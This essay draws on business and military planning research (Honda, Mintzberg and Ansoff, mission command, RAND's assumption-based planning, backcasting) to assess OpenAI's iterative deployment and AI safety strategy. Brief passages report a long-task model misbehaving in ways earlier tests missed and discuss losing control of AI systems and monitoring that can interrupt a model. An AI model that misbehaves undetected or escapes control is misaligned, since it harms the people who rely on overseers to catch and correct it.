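The best-known dispute about emergent strategy concerns Honda's success in the American motorcycle market. Honda opened an American subsidiary in 1959, and five years later it was selling nearly half the motorcycles in the country. In 1975, as Britain's motorcycle industry was collapsing, the Boston Consulting Group explained Honda's success in a report for the British government. According to Kay (2004), in *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, the report portrayed this success as an orchestrated attack on western markets. In this account, Honda made so many small motorcycles for Japan that it could produce them very cheaply, and then used this cost advantage abroad. Harvard Business School turned the report into a case study.

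The management scholar Richard Pascale went to Tokyo in 1982 to interview the executives who had run Honda's American venture, and published their account in 1984. They told him they had had no strategy beyond seeing whether they could sell something in America. The Japanese government let them invest only $250,000, less than half of it in cash. They expected to sell mainly their larger motorcycles, since they couldn't imagine much demand for a 50cc machine in such a big country. But Americans rode further and faster than the Japanese, and the larger machines leaked oil and wore out their clutches. Meanwhile, people kept asking about the 50cc Super Cubs that the staff rode on errands around Los Angeles, and a buyer from Sears telephoned. The executives had held back from selling the Super Cubs because they feared that small machines would spoil Honda's image with serious motorcyclists, but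 once the larger machines failed, they had little else to sell.

To copy Honda, a manager who accepted the consultants' account would study costs and build large factories, while one who accepted Pascale's would send a few people abroad with a mixed stock and watch what customers bought.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Honda's scale in Japan helps explain why it could sell a good small motorcycle so cheaply, and the errands in Los Angeles help explain how it discovered that Americans wanted one. Michael Goold, who had worked on the consultants' report, later defended it on similar grounds. He wrote that the British industry had needed to know what to do next and had not asked for a history of how Honda had reached its position. Mintzberg replied that the report was nevertheless wrong about how Honda found its strategy, and so had misled any manager who tried to learn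 from it.

Hindsight makes it hard to choose between the two accounts. The consultants inferred a clever plan from a result that such a plan could have produced. The executives were remembering events from more than twenty years earlier, and may have enjoyed telling a story about humble improvisation. There is also evidence that Kihachiro Kawashima, who ran the American subsidiary until 1965, made important decisions by following precedents that Honda's chief strategist had set in Japan, which would be neither a plan for America nor mere improvisation. In *Learning from Japan?*, Mair finds that strategy theorists picked out the parts of Honda's history that suited their theories.

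The bigger problem is that the case was studied because Honda succeeded. If Americans had ignored the Super Cub too, the venture would have ended in a small loss, and no professor would have flown to Tokyo to ask about it. Many other companies have presumably gone abroad with only a vague hope and lost money, but nobody knows how many. The case can therefore show that an unplanned strategy sometimes works very well, but not how often.

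### Ansoff and Mintzberg

In a 1990 article, Mintzberg criticized what he called the "design school", in which senior managers compare a company's strengths and weaknesses with the opportunities and threats outside, choose a strategy and hand it to everyone else to carry out. He argued that managers can't learn a company's strengths by discussing them in an office, because nobody knows whether the company is good at something new until it tries. He also argued that when one group chooses the strategy and another carries it out, what the second group learns may never reach the first, and that spelling out a strategy in detail makes it harder to change.

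Igor Ansoff, one of the founders of corporate planning, complained in a 1991 reply to Mintzberg that he had gone from describing how some organisations behave to telling all of them how they should behave, without evidence that they would do better. Ansoff accepted that trial and error works when a company's surroundings change slowly, but he thought that when they change quickly, a company that waits for a pattern to emerge from its own actions will be too late. In 1970, Ansoff and colleagues had found that American firms that planned their acquisitions did better than those that did not.

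Mintzberg replied to Ansoff the same year in "Learning 1, Planning 0", using Honda as his main example. He thought Ansoff had the effect of turbulence backwards, because formal planners can't foresee fast, unpredictable change. But Mintzberg didn't advocate learning alone, and had written elsewhere that a purely emergent strategy leaves nobody in control.

Ansoff and Mintzberg were both partly right about turbulence. Suppose each attempt at something new takes six months and has a 30 percent chance of working. A company with three years can make six attempts and has an 88 percent chance that at least one succeeds. With only one year, it can make two attempts, and the chance falls to 51 percent. So fast change hurts a company that learns by trying things, as Ansoff said. If some analysis beforehand raised each attempt's chance to 50 percent, the company with one year would have a 75 percent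 chance of at least one success. But if the situation is so strange that analysis adds nothing, as Mintzberg feared, the chance stays at 51 percent and the company has lost some time on the analysis.

Ansoff had himself proposed something close to adaptive planning in the 1970s. He suggested that companies respond in stages to weak signals of a coming surprise, making cheap preparations first and larger commitments once they know more. Both sides of the exchange therefore allowed for learning, although its title suggests otherwise.

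### Do organisations that plan perform better?

*Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. The average correlation between strategic planning and performance was 0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.27.

This effect is modest. If planning and performance both follow a bell curve, about 57 percent of the organisations that plan more than the median would also perform above the median, compared with 43 percent of the others. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Judging by that variation, the true correlation in a new setting could be anything from slightly negative to above 0.5. This may be why *Over Half A Century Of Strategic Planning Performance Research* calls the literature's findings mixed and inconsistent.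 Still, TU Dresden's *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023) describes a newer analysis of 183 samples that also finds a positive link, with manufacturing firms benefiting more than others.

The size of the effect depends on what researchers measure and whom they ask. The table gives the correlations that George and colleagues' statistical model implies for formal planning in American companies.

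| What counts as performance | Source of the data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving goals | One survey for both planning and performance | 0.42 |
| Achieving goals | Separate sources | 0.25 |
| Efficiency | One survey for both planning and performance | 0.06 |

The drop from 0.42 to 0.25 suggests that some of the effect comes from managers who think well of their organisation and rate everything about it highly. The top row also uses a measure that favours planners, because an organisation that writes down its goals can more easily report that it achieved them, especially if it chose easy ones. George and colleagues ran two tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. One found a significant problem and the other didn't.

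George and colleagues conclude that critics of strategic planning lack empirical support. That is too strong, because nearly all of the evidence is correlational, and successful organisations may simply have more time and money for planning. The studies also didn't compare fixed plans with flexible ones. They counted an organisation as planning formally if it analysed its situation, set goals and made plans, and the Dutch water planners do all of these too. Organisations that considered many options before choosing did about as well as those that planned formally, which gives little support for fixing one answer early. George and colleagues also found no studies of planning across several organisations that pursue a shared goal, which is the situation in AI strategy.

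### Teaching start-ups to test their ideas

Randomised trials give better evidence about causes. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making*, by Gambardella, Camuffo and Cordova, describes the first of a series, in which 116 Italian start-ups were randomly split into two groups and attended ten training sessions. Both groups learned the same business tools, but founders in the treatment group also learned to use them as a scientist might, by writing down a theory of why customers would pay, deriving predictions from it and testing them.

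*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) added three more trials in Milan, Turin and London, bringing the total to 759 firms. One London founder, who sold consumer electronics, theorized that customers knew little about technology and only wanted their problem solved. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices instead of as products. Those cards sold much better than the rest, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

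| Outcome | Effect of the training |
|---|---|
| Founder ended the project | 9.8 percentage points more likely |
| Founder radically changed the idea exactly once | 8.3 points more likely |
| Founder radically changed the idea more than twice | 3.7 points less likely |
| Revenue | €6,999 higher on average |

The trained founders also gave up about 2.7 weeks sooner. This can help, because a founder who drops a bad idea can spend the time and money on a better one. Camuffo and colleagues think the training worked in two ways. Founders who had a theory could rank their ideas and try the most promising first, so they had less reason to keep switching. They also became more aware of how their theory could be wrong, and demanded better evidence before committing.

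The revenue result is the least reliable. Many of the firms earned nothing, while one earned almost €1.5 million, so a few large earners can move the average a lot. The estimated gain in London was €12,228, but it could easily have been due to chance. *Unleashing the value of a “scientific approach” to entrepreneurship* (Camuffo, Gambardella and Teodorovicz, 2026) cites a study of the same London firms that used the logarithm of revenue, which gives large earners less weight, and found no average gain. Firms with a more developed business benefited from the training, and less developed ones did worse.

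*Causal Reasoning and Performance* (Camuffo, Gambardella and Jannace, 2025) compared founders trained both to build theories and to test them with founders trained only in testing. Across eight trials with 1,556 start-ups, the first group's cumulative sales growth was 1.7 times as high. Training in testing alone brought no significant short-term benefit over no such training. So trial and error seems to work better when people first write down what they expect and why. This supports one part of end-state planning, the explicit causal account in a theory of victory, provided that planners treat it as a hypothesis they may have to drop.

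Camuffo and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all this evidence comes from the network of researchers who developed the approach. They also warn that the approach may work less well under acute time pressure.

### Failures that a market can absorb

The trials at least followed the founders who gave up. Mintzberg's histories could include only organisations that had lasted for decades, and most surveys of planning reach only organisations that still exist. Suppose 100 firms each keep experimenting until they succeed or go bankrupt, and each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of bankruptcy. About 86 firms will succeed and 14 will go bankrupt. A researcher who interviews only the survivors will find that experimenting eventually succeeded at every firm in the sample.

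Investors who knew about the bankruptcies might still be happy with 86 successes, since they can own shares in all 100 firms. But if each attempt were a new kind of AI system, and ruin meant that people lost control of it for good, the same odds would give each attempt a 14 percent chance of catastrophe, and no other firm's success could make up for it. Company studies can therefore help AI strategists think about how organisations learn, but they are a poor guide to how much risk anyone should take to learn.

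### Iterative deployment at OpenAI

OpenAI has an explicit policy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing AI systems in steps, studying what happens and using the lessons to make the next system safer. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, the company says it treats safety as a science, "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". It expects progress towards human-level AI to be continuous, so that developers can learn from each system something about the next.

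OpenAI announced the policy, so it isn't emergent in Mintzberg and Waters's sense. It best fits their process strategy, because the company fixes a procedure for learning and leaves open what it will learn and then build. It could also count as an umbrella strategy if limits such as those in if-then commitments rule out some releases. OpenAI's stated goal, advanced AI that benefits all of humanity, excludes too little to serve as such a limit.

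Competition could also have imposed the policy. A company that must release products quickly to keep its customers would also release them in steps, and might describe this as a safety strategy. Outsiders could tell the difference only if they saw OpenAI hold back a system for safety reasons while its rivals were releasing theirs.

The history of OpenAI's iterative deployment policy is disputed, as Honda's is. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and released progressively larger versions over nine months. In the 2025 document, the company describes this as unusual caution that would suit a world where AI advances in sudden leaps, a view it no longer holds. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, worked on that release and says it was already iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) reports that he accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. He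 worries that the new version subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The staged release is consistent with both accounts, but they lead to different rules about who has to prove what before the next release.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's document for its clarity but strongly disagrees with several of its assumptions, including that there will be no abrupt changes. If a system suddenly gains an ability that its predecessors lacked, their behaviour may reveal little about how the new system will use that ability. Continuous progress can also cause trouble if stronger models arrive faster than the company can correct new kinds of failure.

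OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving staff limited use of a model designed to work on tasks for a long time. The model failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI says the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment. But the company learned this from staff use before any public release, so the episode supports small, reversible trials more than wide deployment.

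It is also unclear what OpenAI would count as evidence against the policy. It could take a successful release as evidence that the policy is safe, and a failure that engineers fix as evidence that the policy helps them learn. The founders in the start-up trials learned to say in advance which result would make them give up. OpenAI could do the same. For instance, it could name a kind of failure that it must never discover through use because nobody could reverse it, and require other evidence before any release that might cause one.

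### Does the AI safety field have a strategy?

The AI safety field consists of many research groups, charities, company teams and government institutes. Some try to understand how AI models work internally, some build controls for models that may be untrustworthy, and others campaign for laws or a halt to AI development. No one directs these groups or has the authority to set bounds for them, so the field as a whole can't have a planned strategy or an umbrella strategy.

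Some AI safety work fits the umbrella type. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. It chose the areas and let applicants choose the projects. Other work looks more like a consensus strategy. Testing models for dangerous abilities has spread through companies, independent groups and government institutes without a central plan, much as television spread through the film board. Groups that want a halt and groups that help a leading company stay ahead have strategies closer to the unconnected type.

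A defender of this arrangement could call it a sensible response to deep uncertainty, because many independent projects are less likely to share one mistake and researchers can move towards whatever turns out to work. But researchers may struggle to tell what works. Honda learned from sales within months that Americans wanted Super Cubs. Researchers who hope to make superhuman AI safe have no equivalent feedback, and they may not find out whether a method works until such a system exists. In the meantime, what spreads through the field may be whatever funders like or whatever AI companies give outsiders access to study. That would also produce a consistent pattern, so the emergence of a pattern is not enough reason to trust it.

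The arrangement also does nothing to ensure that somebody does the necessary but unattractive work. In a market, a company can make money by filling a gap that customers care about. But if no group is preparing inspectors for an AI treaty, for example, nobody loses a sale, and the gap may go unnoticed until a government needs the inspectors.

Funders could improve this without choosing an end state for everyone. They could ask each project team to write down how it expects to reduce the danger and which result would lead it to stop, and then publish the answers. Researchers would see which assumptions many projects share and which tasks no one has taken on. The start-up trials suggest that some projects would then end sooner, and funders could spend the money on those tasks.

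## Military methods for testing assumptions and delegating execution

A research team that writes down how it expects to reduce the danger has begun to list the assumptions behind its plan. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a fuller method that RAND developed for the US Army. The Army had tried to plan its doctrine thirty years ahead by extending current trends. That was reasonable during the Cold War, but after the Soviet empire collapsed, trends were a poor guide even to the next few years.

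Assumption-based planning tests an existing plan rather than producing a new one. Planners ask what the plan takes for granted about the world and prepare for the assumptions that could turn out false. RAND's page about *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a later book on the method, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making.

### Finding the assumptions that matter

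Dewar and colleagues call an assumption important if its failure would force the organisation to change its plans significantly, which is much the same as calling it load-bearing. For example, the Army's draft doctrine assumed that American troops would fight alongside those of other countries. The Army had spent a great deal preparing for this, but the assumption wasn't important because the Army would have operated in the same way without allies. The draft also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective. This assumption was important because the doctrine would have needed significant changes if it proved false.

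Planners can best find a plan's assumptions in statements that involve a trade-off. For example, if an army stresses attack over defence, it must believe something about the world that makes attack the better choice, and planners can ask what that is. They can't learn much from a promise of "the highest quality soldiers", because no army would choose the opposite.

RAND and the Army's drafters agreed that the draft made 23 assumptions, of which 15 were stated and eight were implicit. Among the examples that Dewar and colleagues print, only the implicit assumptions were arguably important.

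An assumption needs attention only if it could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers. To keep recent news from skewing which failures seemed plausible, RAND told 16 analysts and Army officers to imagine that they had been asleep for thirty years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, such as whether any country now had forces that threatened the United States, and then had to guess the Army's new missions. RAND matched the questions with the assumptions and picked four vulnerable ones to study in detail.

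### Signposts, shaping and hedging

Planners then choose signposts for each vulnerable assumption. They also look for shaping actions, which are usually meant to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. For the long-range weapons, one signpost was a foreign demonstration of technology that could defeat precision guidance, and the main shaping action was research on countering such technology.

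Planners find hedging actions by imagining that an assumption has failed, planning for that world, and picking out whatever they would have to start today. Participants in an Army workshop did this for a world in which the United Nations used regional armies to keep the peace. They redesigned the US Army around a small combat force and a large reserve for work inside the United States, and decided they preferred that world to their own.

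Even so, they couldn't name one event that would clearly show this world was emerging. A single UN intervention would prove little, and interventions in three of the next four conflicts would still be ambiguous. Planners in this position have to judge how many ambiguous signs together count as clear evidence.

No organisation can do everything at once, so Dewar and colleagues sort the actions by timing. An action can wait if planners expect a warning early enough to complete it, or if there will be no warning but they could complete it quickly once the assumption has failed. Any other action is a candidate for starting now.

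Hedging can undermine shaping. Someone who meets a wild animal should stand still and look fierce. Backing away to get a head start hedges against an attack but may provoke one. Similarly, a country that prepares to win an AI race in case treaty talks fail may cause the talks to fail. Dewar and colleagues suggest that planners sometimes keep such hedges secret or put them off.

In an example from business, Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. The investment assumed that gas prices would stay high, which depended partly on an informal European limit on Soviet gas. Shell's planners imagined a reforming Soviet Union that would sell much more gas, and watched for the rise of particular reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev. As hedges, Shell worked to make the platform cheaper and avoided paying high prices for other oil companies. When oil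 prices fell, it could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier. The story comes from Peter Schwartz, who had led scenario planning at Shell, so it is an insider's account of a success.

Dewar and colleagues admit that nobody could prove in the short term that the method works. They judge it a success because planners find it useful, but planners can like a method that doesn't improve their decisions.

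They also report a case in which the method failed. The Army had ranked every modernisation project it might want, ignoring cost. This plan covered almost anything that could happen, so its assumptions were too general to be interesting. The method became suitable only after the Army fitted the plan to a budget.

### A test on OpenAI's iterative deployment

RAND has applied the method to public policy, in a study comparing ways of fighting terrorism. beSpacific's *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies* reproduces the study's summary. OpenAI's published policy of iterative deployment is a good candidate for the method because the company is already carrying out the policy. Its decision to learn from releases, rather than rely on theory alone, is a real choice, unlike its aim of benefiting all of humanity, which resembles the promise of high-quality soldiers.

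The table lists five assumptions this choice seems to depend on. OpenAI states the assumption about continuous progress. The others are inferences from the policy, and the signposts and actions are suggestions.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is continuous, so each model teaches something about the next | A model has a dangerous ability that its predecessor showed no sign of | Train models in smaller steps | Prepare safety tests that give no credit for earlier models' good record |
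| Tests and limited use reveal serious failures before wide release | Users find failures that the tests missed | Write tests that models can't easily recognise | Build monitoring that can interrupt a model at work |
| OpenAI can withdraw a harmful model | Essential services come to depend on one model, or someone steals a copy | Improve security | Rehearse an emergency shutdown with major customers |
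| There is time to apply the lessons before the next model | Fixing a failure takes longer than building the next model | Move computing power to safety research | Draft the terms of a pause |
| Rivals leave OpenAI room to hold a model back | Rivals shorten their safety tests | Seek common rules on testing and speed | Help set up an outside body that can block a release |

The assumption about time is under the most strain because AI progress has sped up. Suppose OpenAI needs six months to understand and fix a new kind of failure, and a new model arrives every eight months. The fix is ready two months before the next model. If models arrived 1.9 times as often, in line with METR's estimate of the speed-up, the interval would be 4.2 months and the fix would come almost two months late. AI may also speed up the repair work, so OpenAI would have to track both the repair time and the interval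 between models.

The assumption about tests has partly failed. In 2026, OpenAI gave its staff limited use of a model built for long tasks, and the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. This limited use served as a second safeguard because it revealed the problem before a public release.

The evidence against the assumption of continuity is weaker. AI systems have beaten most forecasts on hard mathematics, but fast progress can still be smooth. An ability that appeared with no trace in the previous model would be much stronger evidence.

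OpenAI could easily withdraw the long-task model because only its own staff were using it. In August 2025, however, it released two other models for anyone to download. It judged them safe enough to release this way, but it can't recall the copies if it has overlooked a danger.

The White House Accord doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model rival companies still gain by hurrying. This is a reason to worry about the assumption, but it isn't evidence that the assumption has failed.

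The timing rule helps OpenAI decide which hedges are urgent. OpenAI can quickly cut off access for a small group of staff, so it can wait until that is necessary. If hospitals and banks relied on a model, an emergency shutdown might take months to prepare, and the failure that required it might come without warning, so OpenAI would have to start preparing early.

The method normally treats assumptions one at a time, which is a serious weakness. Five assumptions can fail in 31 combinations, and the Army's 23 in more than eight million, so Dewar and colleagues advise planners to ignore combinations unless one clearly needs special attention. One clearly does for OpenAI, because if AI sharply accelerated AI research, there would be less time for repairs, each new model might be a larger step, and rivals would have more reason to hurry. New tests, monitoring and a shutdown plan would also need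 many of the same engineers in the same weeks. Most failures in RAND's Californian water study likewise came from three conditions changing together.

### Changing the method but not the purpose

Planners can set signposts only for failures they have imagined. When something else goes wrong, an army depends on whoever first notices that the plan no longer fits the situation. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, gives them the means and a deadline, and leaves the method to them. They may not change the purpose or the desired result, which the commander sets out in a short statement called the commander's intent.

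Suppose a battalion has orders to seize a bridge so that a division can cross the river by dawn. The enemy destroys the bridge, but the battalion's commander finds a ford upstream. Under mission command, the commander should take the ford without waiting for permission. The commander may not choose to chase the retreating enemy instead, because the division would still need to cross the river.

The idea of delegating execution took shape in Prussia. In December 1858, Prince William, the new regent, ordered his generals to stop intervening too early in their subordinates' work. He thought this spoiled the subordinates' enjoyment of the service and kept them from learning independence. Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* describes a general who rebuked a staff officer for calmly carrying out an order, telling him that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when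 to disobey. Conservatives objected that modern infantry attacks were too complicated for everyone to improvise, and wanted standard formations. The army rejected their view in its 1888 field manual, though the argument continued for years.

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) gives an example from 1864. General Grant wrote to General Sherman that he wanted the opposing army broken up and the enemy's war resources damaged as far inland as possible, but he did not propose a plan of campaign.

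A good reason to delegate when information is doubtful is that senior officials may feel more certain of it than the people who gathered it. Popper describes this process as "uncertainty absorption", in which people low in an organisation know how unreliable a piece of intelligence is, but their doubts are lost as others summarise it for the leadership.

American joint doctrine, which covers all the armed services together, puts more weight on the end state. Its planning manual, *Joint Planning*, defines the end state as the conditions that must hold for the commander to have achieved the objectives. Planners work back from these conditions to the objectives and tasks that should bring them about. Popper describes a similar practice in which defence officials agree on scenarios of future conflicts and work back to the forces and skills those conflicts would require. The scenarios take so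 much negotiation that nobody wants to reopen them, and any uncertainty they leave out is then easy to forget.

These two approaches overlap, however. Mission command also needs an end state, because the U.S. Army expects subordinates to use their initiative "to accomplish the desired end state". It differs from detailed planning mainly in how many of the steps the commander prescribes. U.S. Army commanders also adjust this to the task, keeping tighter control of a river crossing, where many units have to act in a set order, than of a pursuit.

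### What historians found

The best evidence for mission command comes from Prussia's wars of 1864 to 1871. Stahel, drawing on the historian Stephan Leistenschneider, reports that relatively young officers showed unprecedented initiative, which sometimes made up for their superiors' mistakes and often contributed decisively to victory. Even then, some senior commanders suppressed initiative, while others had to urge reluctant officers to act.

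The German record in the world wars is much less impressive. In Task & Purpose's *Don't Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command*, the historian Jonathan Boff argues that from 1914 to 1918, mission command was a fiction at the level of divisions and above. The high command came close to it for a few months in 1916, when Crown Prince Rupprecht had a free hand on the Somme. General Ludendorff then took back control, and eventually he was telling frontline divisions where to put individual anti-tank batteries. His subordinates grew afraid to report bad news, so his decisions got worse. Boff thinks that pretending to delegate also harmed the army, because officers never knew how far their authority went.

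For the Second World War, Stahel relies on Marco Sigg's study of three German divisions. Lower-ranking officers seldom acted independently, partly because radio and commanders near the front allowed close control. In 1944 one head of training put deviation from orders at 5 percent. These divisions were mostly defending on the Eastern Front, so officers in a fast advance may have had more freedom. Senior generals, by contrast, claimed too much freedom of action, and some justified operations of their own choosing by saying that their orders were "to destroy the enemy".

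Later armies adopted mission command after setbacks, including the American defeat in Vietnam and Israel's poor performance in the 1973 war. *Transforming Command* (Shamir, 2011) studies the American, British and Israeli armies, which have used it "with mixed success". According to Joint Base Langley-Eustis, the head of the US Army's training command said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere" because leaders' actions didn't match their words.

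These accounts give much the same conditions for delegating execution. Subordinates need to be competent and to share training and doctrine, so that each can guess what the others will do. Superiors have to trust them and accept honest mistakes, and bad news has to reach those superiors. Both also need to belong to one chain of command, in which somebody can settle what the intent means and remove an officer who abuses it. The German generals abused the intent even though they had such a chain.

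Even strong supporters of mission command don't claim that it works for strategy. The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* says it is widely regarded as the best command philosophy in military history, but adds, "For strategy, look elsewhere". Letting subordinates choose their methods does little good when the purpose is bad. Germany could win battles with mission command and still lose two world wars.

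### Does a shared direction for AI rule anything out?

Some AI strategists propose a general direction instead of a detailed end state. It would work rather like commander's intent for companies, governments and researchers who disagree about methods. Candidates include existential security and keeping options open. Forethought published the most developed proposal, Will MacAskill's viatopia, in January 2026. Viatopia is a society on track for a near-best future.

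MacAskill builds on the "long reflection", an earlier idea of his and Toby Ord's, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes its time to work out what a good future would be. A long reflection is only one form that viatopia could take. He borrows John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which rational people want whatever else they want, and suggests that societies have such goods too. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose well, such as open options, time to reflect on values, and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

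A goal can guide action only if it forbids something that somebody wants to do. By that standard, none of these goals is empty.

| Goal | What it rules out | What it leaves in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Existential security | Accepting a small yearly risk of extinction for ever | Whether to seek it through a ban, a single controlled AI or better defences |
| Keeping options open | Giving an AI or a ruler authority that nobody can take back | Whether a pause or a technological lead preserves more options |
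| Viatopia | Both of these, and also a safe world in which nobody can question its values | How much abundance to give up for safety |

Pursuing viatopia and fixing urgent problems can lead to different decisions, although one objection to viatopia is that people who only fix urgent problems may already be pursuing everything on the list. Suppose an AI runs a country's economy far better than its ministers did, and the government proposes to make the arrangement permanent. Someone who looks only at urgent problems might agree, since unemployment and poverty are falling. A supporter of viatopia should oppose the proposal, because later generations couldn't reverse the decision.

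Viatopia is less helpful for the decision that divides AI strategists most. MacAskill asks whether society should speed up AI to cure diseases and create abundance, or slow down to gain wisdom and security. His list includes both abundance and very low risk but doesn't rank them, so a company that wants to hurry and a campaigner for a pause could both cite it. The Army's list of projects had the same problem before anyone set a budget. MacAskill also wants institutions that nobody can easily overturn, which conflicts with keeping options open if those institutions turn out to be flawed.

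MacAskill calls the list illustrative, and a general idea can be useful before anyone has worked out the details. Forethought includes two specific proposals among his publications for the same month, one for an international project to build advanced AI and one for a global convention. People can test specific proposals like these, but fewer people will agree with them, and agreement is what made the general goal attractive.

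### Intent without a commander

Even with a sharper goal, most of the conditions that mission command needs would be missing. Researchers at different AI companies share much of their training, and many have worked at more than one, so they may understand one another's technical choices fairly well. But their employers compete, and the American and Chinese governments trust each other even less than the companies do, and neither takes orders from the other.

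Without a common commander, nobody has the authority to rule that a company has misread the goal. If German generals could use "destroy the enemy" to justify whatever they already wanted, an AI company can do the same with "make AI safe for humanity". A group that wants a halt and a group that wants its own country to lead could both sincerely claim to serve existential security. In an army, a higher headquarters would notice the conflict and order one of them to stop.

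Intent is more promising inside a single organisation. An AI company could tell its engineers that the purpose of a training run is to produce a model the company can control, and authorise any of them to stop the run if they see signs that it won't. Engineers could then act on a fault without a specific rule for it. For this to work, managers would have to support engineers who raise false alarms. If managers punished them instead, the company would repeat the German army's mistake of pretending to delegate.

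Low trust between rivals is a reason for more detailed rules. The U.S. Army has commanders consider trust and shared understanding when they decide how closely to control their subordinates, and rival states have little of either. A workable AI treaty would probably resemble the standard formations that Prussian conservatives wanted more than Grant's letter to Sherman. It would have to specify how much computing power counts as a violation, who may inspect a data centre and how soon inspectors must be let in. Such rules become outdated quickly when the technology changes, so the treaty would also need a procedure for revising them. A shared goal could help the parties choose revisions if it were written precisely enough to show when a party's request conflicted with it.

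## Backcasting workshops and crisis exercises on AI

Rivals who can't agree on a goal for AI can still work out what each goal would require. A 2024 workshop used backcasting to look for paths from today to a desirable future with AI. Far more AI exercises work forward from an imagined crisis, with players deciding what to do next.

### A method for people who distrust forecasts

CIO Wiki's *Backcasting* credits the term to John Robinson, who proposed the method for energy policy in 1982. Robinson wanted planners to choose a future first, then ask whether it was physically possible and which policies would lead to it. Planners who extend a trend instead may never make that choice. If electricity use has been growing by 7 percent a year, a forecaster who extends the trend will tell a power company to double its capacity in ten years. If the company does so, it has to sell the extra power,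 and its low prices may make the forecast come true without anyone having asked whether the country wanted to use twice as much electricity.

*Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) recommended backcasting for changes 20 to 100 years ahead. Planners state their purpose, turn it into targets for a chosen year, describe the present system, and list the outside conditions they will take as given, such as population growth. They then construct a scenario that connects the present to the targets and examine its social, economic and environmental effects. Planners choose the end state first but still test it. If the path proves impossible or its effects are unacceptable, they revise the scenario and try again.

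Karl Dreborg's *Essence of Backcasting* (1996), which The Cynefin Co counts among the defining articles on the method, recommends backcasting for complex problems that markets won't solve and small changes won't fix, especially when the dominant trends are part of the problem. There must also be enough time for deliberate choices to matter. AI meets most of these conditions. If the growth of AI capabilities is itself the danger, planners who extrapolate it learn only when the danger will arrive. But there may not be enough time. Robinson had at least 20 years in mind, and if AI can replace top AI researchers in 2027, planners may have to work with the institutions and data centres that already exist.

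### Two good worlds in 2045

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day backcasting workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington on June 12, 2024. Lempert helped to lead it. The 12 participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and a former member of Congress from each party. Most already had some connection to one of the two organisers.

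The participants formed two groups, and each received a description of a desirable world in 2045. In "Rising Choir", an AI tool collects and combines public opinion so people can decide directly on everything from drinking fountains to treaties. Two humanoid robots per person do more than 95 percent of daily tasks. In "The Singularis", people with AI-enhanced bodies and minds live happily alongside people without enhancements, and everyone works ten hours a week.

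Each group had an hour to imagine that it had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how things had turned out so well. A journalist who covers AI then interviewed a member of each group as if that person were the author. Over lunch, the institute's staff presented three historical cases: machines that displaced workers, the slow spread of electricity with its investment booms and crashes, and the American monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In the afternoon, the groups reworked their stories.

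The Rising Choir group spent much of the morning disputing its scenario. It assumed that the world economy would grow twentyfold by 2045, which would take about 16 percent growth a year from 2025, and participants pointed out that new technology hasn't always raised productivity. The Singularis group did find a path to its scenario. Patients with chronic illnesses would demand AI enhancements as treatment, regulators would approve them, and their use would gradually extend beyond treating illness. A story like this is useful because it identifies a decision that might otherwise go unnoticed, in this case the first approval of an enhancement for someone who isn't ill.

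The discussions became broader after lunch. The Rising Choir group considered how twentieth-century institutions might need to change, and noticed that a political shock could turn its utopia into something much worse. It also concluded that AI would be less transformational than some people expect, which was surprising because the exercise was meant to help participants think beyond present conditions. The Singularis group wanted more flexible regulation, and complained that governments can get little up-to-date technical advice except from people who work for the large technology companies.

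The day's two main policy themes were rules that encourage innovation while protecting the public (including new approaches to monopoly) and international cooperation on regulation. Neither is specific enough for an official to act on. The organisers had also decided to leave existential risk aside, so the workshop provides little evidence about planning back from existential security.

Lempert and colleagues think the history helped widen the afternoon discussions. They may be right, but participants had also already raised their objections that morning, and a second attempt is often better than a first. The organisers did not formally evaluate the effect. They recommend that future workshops survey participants before and after, and give the historical cases to only some groups. They would also let participants write their own scenarios, which would take a second day.

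### Steps that several end states share

Lempert and colleagues expect people to disagree about the ideal future, but think the workshop's method, backcasting, can still reveal near-term policies "compatible with these many envisioned futures". The table gives an invented example with three end states that AI strategists might favour.

| Step today | A lasting halt | One international AI project | Many developers with strong defences |
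|---|---|---|---|
| Hire government staff who can test AI systems | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Develop ways to check what large data centres are doing | Needed | Needed, to find secret rivals | Useful |
| Rush to build more computing power at home | Harmful | Harmful | Possibly useful |
| Release the strongest models for anyone to download | Harmful | Harmful | Disputed |

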